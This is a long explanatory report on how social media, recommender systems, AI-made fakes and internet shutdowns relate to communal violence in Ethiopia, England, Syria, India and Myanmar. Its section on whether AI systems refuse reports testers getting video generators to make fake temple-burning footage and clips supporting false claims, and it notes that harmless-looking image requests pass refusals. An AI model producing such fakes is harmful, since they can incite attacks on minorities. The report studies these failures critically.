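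Amnesty argues that Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in October 2021, contributed to serious abuses against Tigrayans across Ethiopia. It relies on the UN's principles on business and human rights, under which a company contributes to a harm if its conduct materially increases the risk of that harm, even if the conduct would not have been enough to cause it. Amnesty says that Meta's algorithms boosted hateful posts, that its moderation failed to catch them, and that it knew or should have known the danger because it had been warned repeatedly.

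The evidence on moderation and warnings is strong because much of it comes from the company's own staff. The evidence on amplification is weaker. Amnesty reasons that the algorithms must have spread the posts because they determine what appears in people's feeds. But that is true of every post on Facebook, so it doesn't show how many more people saw these posts because of the ranking. As in Myanmar, only the company could say.

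It is even harder to say how much Facebook contributed to the war as a whole, in which up to 600,000 civilians may have died, according to an estimate Amnesty cites. The authorities cut off telecommunications in Tigray for nearly two years, so most people there could not read or answer what others wrote about them. As in Myanmar, no study has measured what the attackers had seen on Facebook, and political leaders were spreading the same message. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" in a Facebook post in July 2021, but he could also reach the public without Facebook.

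A UN commission of experts on Ethiopia concluded in October 2023 that hate speech, particularly online, had stoked tensions between communities, and asked for further independent investigation of how far this had led to violence. The Oversight Board had recommended an independent assessment in December 2021. Meta replied that it would "assess the feasibility" of one, but as of October 2023 Amnesty had found no sign that work had begun.

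Meta told Amnesty that it could now review posts in four Ethiopian languages and that in 2021 it had improved its reporting tools, invested in automatic detection and hired more Ethiopians. It disagreed with the report's findings but declined to elaborate because of a court case in Kenya. It did not answer when Amnesty asked whether it had used break-glass measures in Ethiopia, although the question was simple and factual and a yes would have helped its defence.

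### The case in Kenya

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Nairobi on 14 December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty researcher whom Facebook users had also threatened, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group. Amnesty is an interested party in the case, so its report partly represents one side. The petitioners want a fund for victims of violence that Facebook posts incited. Fortune (2022) reported the amount as about $2 billion, and allAfrica later reported $2.4 billion. According to Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case*, they also want Meta to hire enough moderators and change the algorithm to demote incitement, starting with the emergency steps that Facebook took after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

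Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not registered in Kenya, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). It also cited Facebook's terms of service, which send disputes to American courts. In April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi refused to strike out the petition. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the court's jurisdiction rested on the moderation centre in Nairobi, which was still reviewing posts for Facebook when the petitioners filed. The court also held that the case raised questions important enough for a larger bench of judges.

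The ruling decided where the petitioners could sue and left open whether their claims were right. Nearly four years after the filing, the court has yet to hear the main arguments. It set its next hearing, on 12 November 2026, to consider whether the petitioners could add new evidence, which Meta opposed. If the case reaches a full hearing, the petitioners could press Meta for records of who saw the "BDU Staff" posts and how the posts reached them. American courts dismissed the Rohingya refugees' case before it reached that stage.

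Gathimba writes that the truce that ended the Tigray war in November 2022 has collapsed. Meta covers more Ethiopian languages and has better tools than it did in 2020, but the time it takes to act on reports like Abrham Meareg's, which went unanswered for four weeks, would be a better measure of its readiness.

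## False and AI-made content before riots, 2024 to 2026

Facebook had 25 days to act on the posts about Meareg Amare. Three other outbreaks of violence, in England, Syria and India, began within two days of a false claim spreading online. Officials have blamed AI-made content only for the one in India, a clash in the city of Ujjain, and the police are the only source for that claim.

### A false name in Southport

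On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Police did not name the suspect. Within hours, posts on X gave his name as Ali Al-Shakati and described him as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat the year before. The name was invented. The killer was Axel Rudakubana, who was British and born in Cardiff.

The next evening a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport and the police guarding it. Riots followed in more than twenty towns and cities, and on 4 August rioters tried to set fire to a Rotherham hotel with asylum seekers inside. Nobody died in the riots, but police made more than 1,000 arrests.

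The false claim was text, and there is no good evidence that AI wrote it. AI images came later and were mostly propaganda. One showed a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt in front of bearded men outside Parliament, one of them waving a knife. It had about 900,000 views on X, but few people could have mistaken it for a news photograph.

Recommender systems played a clearer part. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, counted more than 30,000 mentions of the false name on X by the following afternoon. X listed the name among its trending topics in the UK, and TikTok suggested it to people searching for news about Southport. This is better evidence of amplification than anything from Myanmar or Ethiopia, because outsiders could see the recommendations. It doesn't show how many people joined a riot because of what they were shown.

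The timing suggests that the false name, Ali Al-Shakati, was not the only cause. Police had already said the name was wrong, and on 1 August a judge allowed the media to name Rudakubana, but some of the worst riots came the following weekend. Hostility to asylum seekers also predated the rumour. In February 2023 a crowd fought police outside an asylum hotel in Knowsley, also on Merseyside, after a video of a man talking to a schoolgirl spread online.

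### A voice recording in Syria

In late April 2025 a recording of a man insulting the Prophet Muhammad spread on Syrian social media. People attributed it to Marwan Kiwan, a Druze cleric. The Druze are a religious minority that makes up about 3% of Syria's population. Kiwan denied it in a video and asked viewers to compare his voice with the one in the "fabricated false recording", according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. The Interior Ministry's first inquiry also found he was not responsible, Euronews (2025) reported.

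The most authoritative finding is in the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria's *International Human Rights Law and International Humanitarian Law violations*, which describes the recording as "wrongly attributed to a Druze Sheikh". That doesn't establish that the recording was made with AI. The voice could belong to another man, an impersonator or a voice-cloning program, and nobody has published an audio analysis that would settle the matter.

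Kiwan's earlier posts made the attribution easier to believe. Aymenn Jawad Al-Tamimi, an analyst who has known him for years, writes in the Middle East Forum's *The Recent Violence Against Druze in Syria* that Kiwan had posted criticism of Islam and the Prophet. A forger could have picked him because of those posts.

Calls to defend the Prophet's honour followed, some of them hostile to the Druze in general. Gunmen from Mleiha, a mainly Sunni town, advanced on Jaramana, a largely Druze suburb of Damascus. New Lines Magazine's *Syria's Druze Are Wary in the Wake of Attacks* describes armed men arriving at a checkpoint at 2 a.m. and arguing with the Druze guards about the clip. PBS News' *At least 10 killed in Syria after clashes sparked by audio clip* (2025) reported the first day's death toll. The fighting spread to other Druze areas, and within days more than 80 people had died, according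 to local authorities quoted in DW's *Latest deadly violence in Syria* (2025).

The gunmen had other reasons to attack. Al-Tamimi thinks some wanted revenge for a security incident in Jaramana in March. Many Syrians also saw the Druze as allies of Israel, or as separatists because they refused to let outside forces police their towns. Weapons were widespread after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government the previous December. Al-Tamimi insists that the clip was the root of the violence and objects to explanations that play it down. The clip probably explains why the attack came that week, but it would have had far less effect if the men it angered had not owned machine guns.

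A much larger wave of violence in July killed more than 1,700 people, most of them Druze, in Suwayda, the province where most Syrian Druze live. The immediate trigger was the kidnapping of a Druze merchant on 11 July, not fake content. But the UN commission argues that the danger to civilians should have been foreseeable, partly because sectarian rhetoric had increased after the false attribution in April. The recording gave at most two days' warning of the fighting in Jaramana, but the two together gave about eleven weeks' warning of the killing in Suwayda.

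### The mosque in Ujjain

Ujjain, a Hindu holy city in Madhya Pradesh, is widening its roads for a pilgrimage in 2028. The plan required removing part of a historic mosque, the Shahi Masjid. On the morning of 28 September 2026, a crowd near the mosque threw stones at police, who used tear gas and batons. *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive* (Mehta, 2026) reported six injured officers, and the coverage mentions no deaths. The clash is a borderline case of communal violence because the crowd fought the police rather than another religious group.

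Police told reporters that posts had falsely claimed the whole mosque was coming down. Some posts compared it to the Babri Masjid, the mosque in Ayodhya that a Hindu mob destroyed in 1992, according to the newspaper Jagran (2026). Nai Dunia, a Hindi daily, gives the fullest account in *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026). According to the police, one man used Instagram on 27 September to call people to a nearby square, and another account posted a video asking them to come to the mosque at 2 a.m. On Monday morning a third man posted a video of himself saying that police had arrived with an excavator and urging everyone to hurry to the mosque. Police say two other accounts posted reels with AI-made content.

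The police account doesn't support the claim in Kumar's (2026) *How AI Was Misused To Create Communal Clashes* that one fake AI video caused the entire clash. Jagran reports that officers were still investigating what part the posts had played, and the most direct call to gather, the excavator video, apparently showed only a man talking to a camera. The police also have a reason to favour the AI explanation, since a crowd deceived by fakes is less embarrassing for the city than one with a real grievance.

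Many protesters had a real grievance. The New Indian Express' *Madhya Pradesh* (2026) reports that Muslims gathered overnight to oppose the planned removal of part of the mosque. The city's chief Muslim cleric said that an overnight agreement had settled the dispute, according to IANS's *Ujjain Shahi Masjid issue already resolved* (2026), but not everyone accepted the agreement. The state leader of AIMIM, a party with mainly Muslim support, accused some people of bargaining the mosque away to protect their businesses.

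Even the size of the demolition was unclear. Mehta quotes officials who said it covered about nine feet by four (36 square feet). *Ujjain Shahi Masjid Minar Removal* (Batta, 2026) gives 160 square feet, including a minaret and a prayer room. Three days after the clash, part of the 120-foot minaret fell on the mosque during the work and damaged it slightly. The city's top official called it an accident and asked residents to ignore rumours, but anyone who had believed the original rumour could now point to real damage.

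### What generative systems change

Rumours and miscaptioned footage contributed to riots long before AI. On the day of the Ujjain clash, the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) published a fact-check of a video said to show a 136-year-old mosque in Kolkata being demolished to make way for a Hindu temple. The footage came from Bangladesh.

A forger using old footage could not have shown the Shahi Masjid collapsing, because it hadn't collapsed. A generative system can show a particular building, with the right minarets, on the morning that a crowd is deciding whether to gather. This is probably a bigger change than the fall in cost, since putting a false caption on old footage was already free. Generative systems also let forgers produce speech in languages they don't speak, which could matter where people trust messages in their mother tongue more than those in a national language.

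It is less clear that more fakes would cause more violence, because people have limited time to look at their phones and the fakes may have to share the same audience. Suppose, using invented figures, that each fake has a one in 1,000 chance of setting off a clash. A hundred fakes would have about a 10% chance of setting off at least one, and a thousand would have a 63% chance. But if the thousand had to share the audience that the hundred had, each would have only a one in 10,000 chance, and the total would still be about 10%. Volume could matter more under engagement ranking, because a forger could post fifty versions of a rumour and promote whichever one spread best.

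Generative systems don't create the demand for such stories. Many people in England were ready to believe that a child killer was an asylum seeker, and a name and one sentence of text were enough to convince them. Whether anyone sees a fake depends on feeds, group chats and influencers. Mehta reports that five of the ten people whom police first named over the Ujjain clash were social media influencers, who already had an audience.

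Counts of AI-made items would show how much of the false material is new, but there are few good ones. Meta said that AI-made content was less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the major elections of 2024. That figure is two years old, comes from the company itself and covers elections rather than riots. The best-known figure from Ujjain counts blocked accounts and pages rather than AI-made items. Police had more than 100 Instagram and Facebook accounts and pages blocked, according to Nai Dunia's *शाही मस्जिद* (2026), for reasons that included inflammatory posts and viral clips of the unrest as well as fakes.

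A useful count would sort every false item that fact-checkers found during one crisis into AI-made content, miscaptioned content and plain rumour. It would also record how many people saw each item, because one false name on a trending list matters more than a hundred AI images with 50 views each.

### Whether AI systems refuse

Companies train their generative systems to refuse some requests, and outsiders have tested how well this works. In June 2025 reporters at Time used Veo 3, Google's video generator, to make realistic footage of a crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple. That October NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 for clips supporting 20 false claims and got clips for 16. These results show that companies released powerful video tools before their refusals were reliable. Companies have changed their systems since, so the results are a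 poor guide to how often current ones refuse.

Better refusals by AI systems would stop only some dangerous content. A system can easily recognise a request for a speech urging people to kill their neighbours, but a request for a picture of an excavator beside a mosque looks harmless, and an architect or a newspaper might have good reasons to make one. The danger comes from the caption, the town and the date, which the user need not mention. Susan Benesch's point that nobody can list dangerous words applies to pictures too. A company that refused every image of a damaged mosque would mostly frustrate honest users, and a determined forger could switch to a freely downloadable model without such limits.

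Marking AI-made content may therefore be more useful than refusing to make it. Google puts an invisible watermark in the video its systems generate. If the Ujjain reels came from a tool that does this, its maker could check them for the watermark, and the public would not have to rely on the police to learn whether they were AI-made. Watermarks would not have helped in Southport, where the false claim was text, and a missing watermark would not have proved that the Syrian recording was genuine.

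### Low risk in England, high risk in India

When the 2024 riots began, the UK was not among the 30 countries that the Early Warning Project considered most at risk of a new mass killing. India ranks fourth for 2025–26, with an estimated risk of 7.5%. Southport and Ujjain don't show that the ranking failed in England or succeeded in India, because the project forecasts mass killings and neither case came near that scale.

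The ranking could not be a good guide to both riots and mass killings, because riots are so much more common. In the Indian hashtag study by Schutte and colleagues, an attack on Muslims or Christians took place somewhere in the ten states about every five days. Anyone could predict without a model that India will have another such attack this month. A police chief needs to know which city and which day, and a national estimate for two years doesn't provide that.

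The causes also differ. Many of the project's variables, such as coup attempts, concern organised armed groups, which a riot doesn't need.

The ranking may still help to show how far violence could go once it starts. In England the police and courts worked, few rioters had guns, and the riots ended in little more than a week without a death. In Syria the government barely controlled its own forces, and some of the attackers in Jaramana may have had links to them. More than 80 people died in Syria in the violence that followed a dispute over an audio clip, and worse violence followed in July. Three cases can't prove that structural risk determines how a riot ends, but they suggest using the ranking to decide how to respond to a rumour. The same rumour deserves a faster and larger response in a country where armed groups could exploit it.

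### How much warning a trigger gives

| Episode | False content | Made with AI? | Time from its spread to violence | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southport, 2024 | Invented name and asylum claim | No good evidence | Just over a day | None in the riots |
| Jaramana, 2025 | Recording with the wrong name attached | Not established | One to two days | More than 80 within days |
| Ujjain, 2026 | Claims that the whole mosque was coming down | Partly, according to police | Less than a day | None reported |

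The Syrian figure is a range because accounts differ. The Media Line's *Syria Probes Viral Blasphemous Audio as Sectarian Unrest Turns Deadly* (2025) reports that the clip went viral late on a Saturday and fighting began on Monday night, while New Lines Magazine reports that the clip spread only the day before the fighting. Anyone trying to respond had even less time, because they first had to notice the claim, check it and decide what to do. People had already died when the Interior Ministry announced its finding about the recording.

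Nobody could have forecast the Southport murders from data about Southport, or known in advance that someone would put Kiwan's name on a recording. Ujjain was different because the demolition had a date. The police chief said that officers had expected trouble, and they stopped people at the district border the night before. A riot still broke out, although these preparations may have kept it small. Court rulings, religious processions and elections also have dates, so a calendar of tense local events might give weeks of warning, compared with hours from monitoring false posts.

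Once a false claim is circulating, a call to gather is probably a better warning sign of violence than the claim. False claims about religious minorities circulate all the time, and most don't lead to violence. Before the violence in all three places, people publicly urged others to act, and in Southport and Ujjain they named a place and a time. One Telegram message announced a protest near the Southport mosque for 8 p.m. on 30 July. Monitors can spot such a call without working out whether AI made any of the content.

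But calls to gather also lead to false alarms. A list of immigration lawyers' offices and other targets for the evening of 7 August 2024 circulated, and police in England readied about 6,000 officers for more than 100 gatherings. Few rioters came, and thousands of counter-protesters filled the streets. As with Kenya's peaceful election, it is impossible to know whether the list was an empty threat or the police and counter-protesters deterred the rioters.

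## Experiments that change what feeds show

Researchers cannot tell from the Southport riots how much difference X's recommendations made. But several teams have measured the effect of ranking by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users and leaving everyone else's alone.

### Random posts for two million Indian users

The largest such experiment took place in India. Kalra worked with a platform similar to TikTok that has about 200 million users and is given the pseudonym TipTop in the research. In February 2023, two million randomly chosen users lost their personalised feeds, while another six million kept theirs for comparison.

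TipTop's algorithm learns a list of numbers that summarises each user's tastes, then ranks new posts by how well they match it. Kalra replaced the lists of two million users with random numbers close to the average user's. Their feeds became roughly a random draw from everything people had posted in their language. This reduced the abuse shown to users who had been seeing a lot of it and increased it for those who had been seeing very little.

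Kalra reports first-month results for 231,814 active users of the platform in Hindi. A Google tool scored the text of each post for toxicity, roughly meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.

| First month | All users | Fifth with the most toxic feeds beforehand | Fifth with the least toxic feeds beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts seen with the ordinary feed | 19 | 38 | 10 |
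| Change in toxic posts seen with the random feed | −27% | −49% | about +30% |
| Change in all posts seen | −14% | −23% | no fall |
| Change in toxic posts shared | −20% | −34% | no rise |

Users with the random feed also spent 35% less time on the platform, or about two and a half hours less a month. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), Kalra's paper on the experiment, attributes the 27% fall in toxic views mainly to people drawn to toxic posts using the platform less. The figures roughly support this, since the fifth of users with the most toxic feeds saw about 40% of all the toxic posts and cut their viewing the most. If everyone had viewed fewer posts but kept the same mix, toxic views would have fallen by about 17%. The change in the mix accounts for the other ten points.

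Among the users who had lost personalisation, those with the most toxic feeds reported in a later survey that they were spending more time on other apps. They probably saw some toxic posts there, so the 27% overstates how much their total exposure fell.

Users with the random feed were also 18% more likely than users with the ordinary feed to share a toxic post after seeing one. Few of them were searching for such posts, since searches produced only 0.01% of the posts people viewed.

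### Whether ranking creates the demand

During a month without TipTop's feed, the people who had seen the most toxic posts shared a larger proportion of the ones they still came across. The people who had seen the fewest were shown more but didn't share more. This is evidence against the argument, often made by critics of recommender systems, that feeds teach people to want extreme posts, because a month without the feed should then have weakened the appetite. Kalra's surveys, which were large enough to detect a gap of five percentage points, found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups of users. In Kalra's model, cutting the toxic share of someone's feed by 1% lowers the toxic share of what they pass on by only 0.16%.

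The 18% rise may occur because some people share a fixed number of posts, however many they see. Someone who forwards one nasty joke a day to a WhatsApp group will share a larger fraction of the jokes when the feed shows fewer. That would still suggest that demand doesn't depend much on the feed.

A more serious objection is that the algorithm had already had time to shape people's tastes. The average user in the experiment joined TipTop in 2022, and one month may be too short to undo months of habit. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found this kind of lasting effect in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or in date order. People who switched from date order to the algorithm became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard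 deviations, while people who switched the other way didn't change.

Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after turning it off. The people who had originally chosen date order may also have differed from the others in ways the survey didn't capture.

TipTop users rarely follow one another, so a lasting effect would have to come from changes in their tastes rather than in the accounts they follow. To test for such an effect, Kalra would have needed to give new users random feeds from their first day and compare them a year later with new users on the ordinary feed. But the experiment excluded anyone who joined after it began.

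Even if the algorithm creates no demand for toxic posts, it helps to meet that demand. The users with the most toxic feeds saw half as many toxic posts without personalisation. A rumour is most dangerous when it reaches the people most ready to believe it, and personalisation is designed to find people who will respond to a post.

### Re-ranking trials in the United States

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of volunteers. Some saw posts in date order, some saw fewer posts from like-minded sources, and some saw no reshared posts. None of these changes detectably affected political polarization. Gauthier and colleagues' result suggests this may be partly because a feed in date order still shows posts from accounts that the algorithm may have led people to follow. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*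 gives another reason, which is that the academics could test only changes Meta had approved.

Researchers have since found a way to change feeds without a platform's help. Volunteers install a browser extension that intercepts the feed, sends the posts to the researchers' server and displays them in a new order.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a feed experiment on X in the summer of 2024, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. The team treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four of them. About one in ten posts in the volunteers' ordinary feeds met that threshold.

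Piccardi and colleagues ran two one-week experiments. One, with 727 volunteers, moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other, with 529, added more. About half of each group kept the ordinary feed for comparison. Moving the posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91% and made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding posts raised exposure by 23% and made people feel 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change in feeling with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility.

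The 95% interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The warming was also surprisingly small given that people lost nearly all the hostile posts from their feeds. People felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but these differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. The study did not test whether the warmth lasted beyond the following day.

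The preprint found no significant change in how much people used X. The Decoder reports that in the published version, volunteers with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test, with 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. It lasted from September 2024 to February 2025. A control group kept the ordinary feeds, and everyone else got one of five new rankings:

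- One moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- Another did the same but also moved down insults and outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model thought both Republicans and Democrats would value.
- A fourth inserted posts that went against political stereotypes.
- The last added news from 95 reliable outlets.

Hostility between the parties fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankings. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of hostility to the 49th. The ranking that moved down outrage and the one that added news each reduced hostility by just over 0.04 standard deviations. Volunteers spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of the rankings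 that added news and unexpected opinions.

Stray and colleagues tested changes that a platform could keep permanently. The longer period makes a novelty effect less likely. But the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

The psychologist William Brady and colleagues built three feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders design their own, and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed them in date order, and one reduced the prominence of the most prolific and extreme accounts. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content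 than the date-order feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a similar experiment on Twitter, in which engagement ranking amplified posts hostile to the other side and users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

People on Bluesky's engagement feed came to think their network was more hostile to the other party than it was. They also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, though published accounts differ on the direction. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that they thought their network was less tolerant of such posts than it was, perhaps because they saw so many people objecting. A quotation in the university's press release implies the opposite. Kellogg Insight is probably right, because the direction surprised the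 researchers, according to the same press release. If so, the experiment does not support the worry that a hostile feed makes abuse look normal.

People on the engagement feed didn't post, like or share significantly differently from the others, and hardly anyone interacted with toxic posts. Brady concluded that engagement ranking "shapes the informational environment more reliably than it shapes individual actions".

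### From exposure to violence

| Experiment | Length | What people saw | What people did on the platform | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra, India | 1 month | 27% fewer toxic posts | 35% less time, 20% fewer toxic shares | No difference found |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | More conservative and activist posts | More engagement | More conservative on policy, no more hostile to the other party |
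| Piccardi and colleagues, X, hostile posts moved down | 1 week | 91% fewer hostile posts | No significant change in the preprint | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues, Facebook, X and Reddit | Up to 5 months | Five new mixes of posts | Seconds a day more or less | 0.027 standard deviations less hostile |
| Brady and colleagues, Bluesky, engagement ranking against date order | 8 weeks | 37% to 80% more outrage and political posts | No significant change | Others seemed more hostile |

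None of these experiments measured violence. Only Kalra's took place in a country with a high estimated risk of mass killing, India, which the Early Warning Project ranked eighth for 2022–23. Facebook planned to test its reshare limits in at-risk countries, but that test would also have measured content rather than violence.

The effects in the table get smaller the further an outcome is from the feed itself. Researchers can change what people see by a quarter or by nine-tenths, but attitudes move by a degree or two, if at all. A company that reports a large fall in harmful posts has therefore shown only that it can change what people see, which is the easiest part of the remedy.

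Stray and colleagues came closest to measuring violence by asking volunteers whether it was ever acceptable to threaten the other party's leaders and whether violence for political ends was justified. Support for violence rose by 0.020 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the 95% interval rules out a fall of more than about 0.015. The new rankings made people slightly less hostile to the other party but not noticeably less willing to excuse violence against it. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether hostility between parties leads to support for violence.

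The trials also mostly tested whether feeds change attitudes, which is the slowest way a feed could lead to an attack. None tested whether ranking helps a false report reach a crowd within hours or helps attackers find one another. Kalra deliberately chose a calm period so that the results would apply more widely. But the German study by Müller and Schwarz linked Facebook use with attacks on refugees mainly in weeks when anti-refugee posting was heavy, and an experiment in a calm period could miss such an effect.

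Toxicity is also a poor measure of danger. A ranking change could cut toxic posts by 27% without affecting the slogan "Jai Shri Ram" or a calmly worded false report that a mosque is being demolished.

### What a trial on individuals can miss

All these researchers assigned feeds to individuals, which works well for measuring individual outcomes such as opinions. But a riot affects everyone in a town, whichever feed they have, so comparing people with the new feed to people with the old one can't show whether the new feed made the riot more likely.

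Suppose a town has 10,000 users, 1.2% of whom would join a crowd after a false rumour, and the crowd attacks only if at least 100 people come. 120 people would come, so the crowd would attack. If a new ranking cut each user's chance of joining to 0.9% and everyone had it, 90 people would come and there would be no attack. If researchers gave it to only 1% of users, about 119.7 people would come on average and the attack would go ahead, so the trial would find no effect on violence.

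Asking volunteers whether they had joined an attack would not help much, because so few people do. Germany has about 82 million people, so even if a different person had carried out each of the 3,335 incidents in the German study, a random sample the size of Stray and colleagues' would include fewer than one attacker on average. Volunteers who install an extension for a small payment are probably also less likely than average to be attackers. Kalra's users had not volunteered, but had agreed to experiments in TipTop's terms of service and didn't know they were in one. This made them more representative, but it also meant that nobody asked whether they wanted to take part in this particular experiment.

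Rumours also pass by word of mouth from one group to the other, so the groups end up more alike than they would if whole towns had different feeds.

Kalra's random feed reached 1% of TipTop's users, so influencers had no reason to change what they posted. If a platform changed everyone's feed, influencers might no longer benefit from provoking outrage. Because of such effects, Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger impact than their trial suggests.

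They may be right, but wider adoption could also weaken the benefit. In India, the people most drawn to toxic posts spent more time on other apps. If a platform drove them all away at once, they might gather on an app with fewer moderators and organise more easily there. Kalra concludes that regulators would have to cover several platforms together.

Assigning each town or district entirely to one feed or the other would avoid most of these problems, but researchers would need data on a great many attacks to detect a modest effect on violence, as with Facebook's reshare limits. They could learn more quickly from outcomes that come shortly before violence, such as how many people in a town see a false report before anyone corrects it, or how many turn up after a public call to gather. These outcomes are common enough to count and can be measured for a whole town.

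## Shutdowns, forwarding limits and leaving the platform

An internet shutdown changes what everyone in an area can see, which none of the feed experiments did. Economists can count the protests and attacks that follow. Fertig's *Technology of liberation or control?* cites a count of nearly 300 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, the most in any year on record. Governments often say they are trying to prevent unrest.

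### Cutting off mobile data in Myanmar

In March 2021, six weeks after its coup, Myanmar's army ordered phone companies to block mobile data nationwide. Fertig, an economist, used the order to estimate how internet access affects protest and violence.

A shutdown can only matter where people were online, so any effect should be larger in better-connected places. Fertig mapped the mobile signal across Myanmar to estimate how many people in each township had reliable coverage. Fertig then compared well-connected and poorly connected townships before and after the shutdown order, using ACLED's records of protests and violence and more than 17 million Facebook posts.

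Daily Facebook posts fell by more than half and protests by about 25%. For every extra 10,000 people with internet access in a township, posts fell a further 2–3% and protests a further 8–9% over the following weeks. Fertig found no matching effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians, so the shutdown suppressed peaceful protest but apparently did not reduce violence.

This evidence has some problems. ACLED learns about events from news reports and local sources, many of which depend on the internet. If attacks in well-connected townships went unreported during the shutdown, an unchanged count could hide a rise in violence. Missing reports could also explain part of the fall in protests. Soldiers were also killing protesters in the big cities that month, which might have kept people there at home even if their phones had worked.

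The internet was also heavily restricted before the order. Padmanabhan, Filastò and colleagues measured the blocking and found that it grew from haphazard bans on social media to the loss of mobile data and a nearly complete disconnection every night. Fertig therefore measured the effect of tightening existing restrictions, which may differ from the effect of cutting off an open internet.

Later shutdowns still reduced Facebook activity but had no significant effect on protest. Fertig thinks this is because people had stopped discussing politics online as the army arrested more of them for their posts. Over the longer run, however, internet access is associated with more political violence and more military control, as Innovations for Poverty Action, which supported the early stages of the research, reports in *Technology of Liberation or Control?* This could mean the internet helps armed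 groups organise, or that the army and its opponents fight hardest over well-connected places.

None of this evidence tests how shutdowns affect communal riots. Most of the violence in Myanmar after the coup involved soldiers and armed resistance groups. An army does not need mobile data to attack a village, but a crowd that gathers because of a rumour might.

### India's local shutdowns

India is the obvious place to study how shutdowns affect riots. When *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) examined the effect of shutdowns on collective action, India's state governments had carried out about half of the world's known shutdowns. HuffPost India's *Kashmir Blackout Could Backfire* counts 349 shutdowns in India between 2012 and 2019.

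Rydzak concluded that blackouts push protesters from peaceful tactics towards violent ones, which need less coordination. A crowd can throw stones without first agreeing on a route and a time, as a large march must. Rydzak's conclusion fits Fertig's finding that a shutdown reduced protest but not violence. But Indian officials tend to order shutdowns when they expect trouble, so those days would probably have been more violent than others anyway. Rydzak's result is a reason to doubt that shutdowns calm crowds, but it is weaker evidence that they make crowds more violent.

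In India, Schutte and colleagues found that Hindu nationalist hashtags stopped predicting attacks on minorities during internet outages. This does not show that attacks fell, since they could have continued at the same rate for other reasons. In Germany, Müller and Schwarz found that outages alone did not consistently reduce attacks on refugees.

The evidence suggests that shutdowns don't protect people from an army, but it is too thin to show whether a short, local shutdown can stop a riot. Officials still use shutdowns in much less serious situations. On 23 July 2026, India's Home Ministry cited public safety when it suspended mobile internet within 1.5 km of a student protest in Delhi about examination irregularities. *Cost of Access* (Azim, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted more than two days and that a petition to the Delhi High Court alleges it violated constitutional rights.

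### Lost warnings and lost evidence

Shutdowns also cut off people who are trying to escape. The Eco-Business article *In Myanmar's rebel strongholds, internet can mean life or death* quotes a farmer in the Sagaing region, a centre of resistance to the army. He said that soldiers had ambushed a nearby village in May 2022 and killed nine people, and he thought some of them might have lived if a warning had reached them. His own area had been without internet for more than a year.

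The army has since moved from national shutdowns to local ones, which it often imposes before attacking. A sudden loss of signal could therefore be a warning sign that people abroad can monitor. Its value as a forecast would depend on how many local shutdowns are not followed by an attack.

Shutdowns also suppress evidence. Before the army cut off mobile data, activists had been using Facebook to document its abuses. Courts and forecasters both need such records. Systems like VIEWS and CAST learn from reported violence, so a place that nobody can report from may look calmer than it is.

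Shutdowns do the most harm where the state is a party to the violence. The Asia Foundation's *In Southeast Asia, Violent Conflicts Move Online* warns that policing the internet can make violence worse in such places, because many of the region's conflicts come from grievances against the state. A structural risk model would flag many of these countries, so recommending shutdowns wherever the forecast risk was high would often mean recommending them to the likely attacker.

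### Sri Lanka's platform blocks

Sri Lanka's government has tried a narrower measure, blocking particular platforms and leaving the rest of the internet on. In March 2018 Sinhalese Buddhist crowds attacked Muslim homes, shops and mosques around the city of Kandy. The government declared a state of emergency, imposed a curfew and sent in troops. It also blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and the messaging app Viber for about a week.

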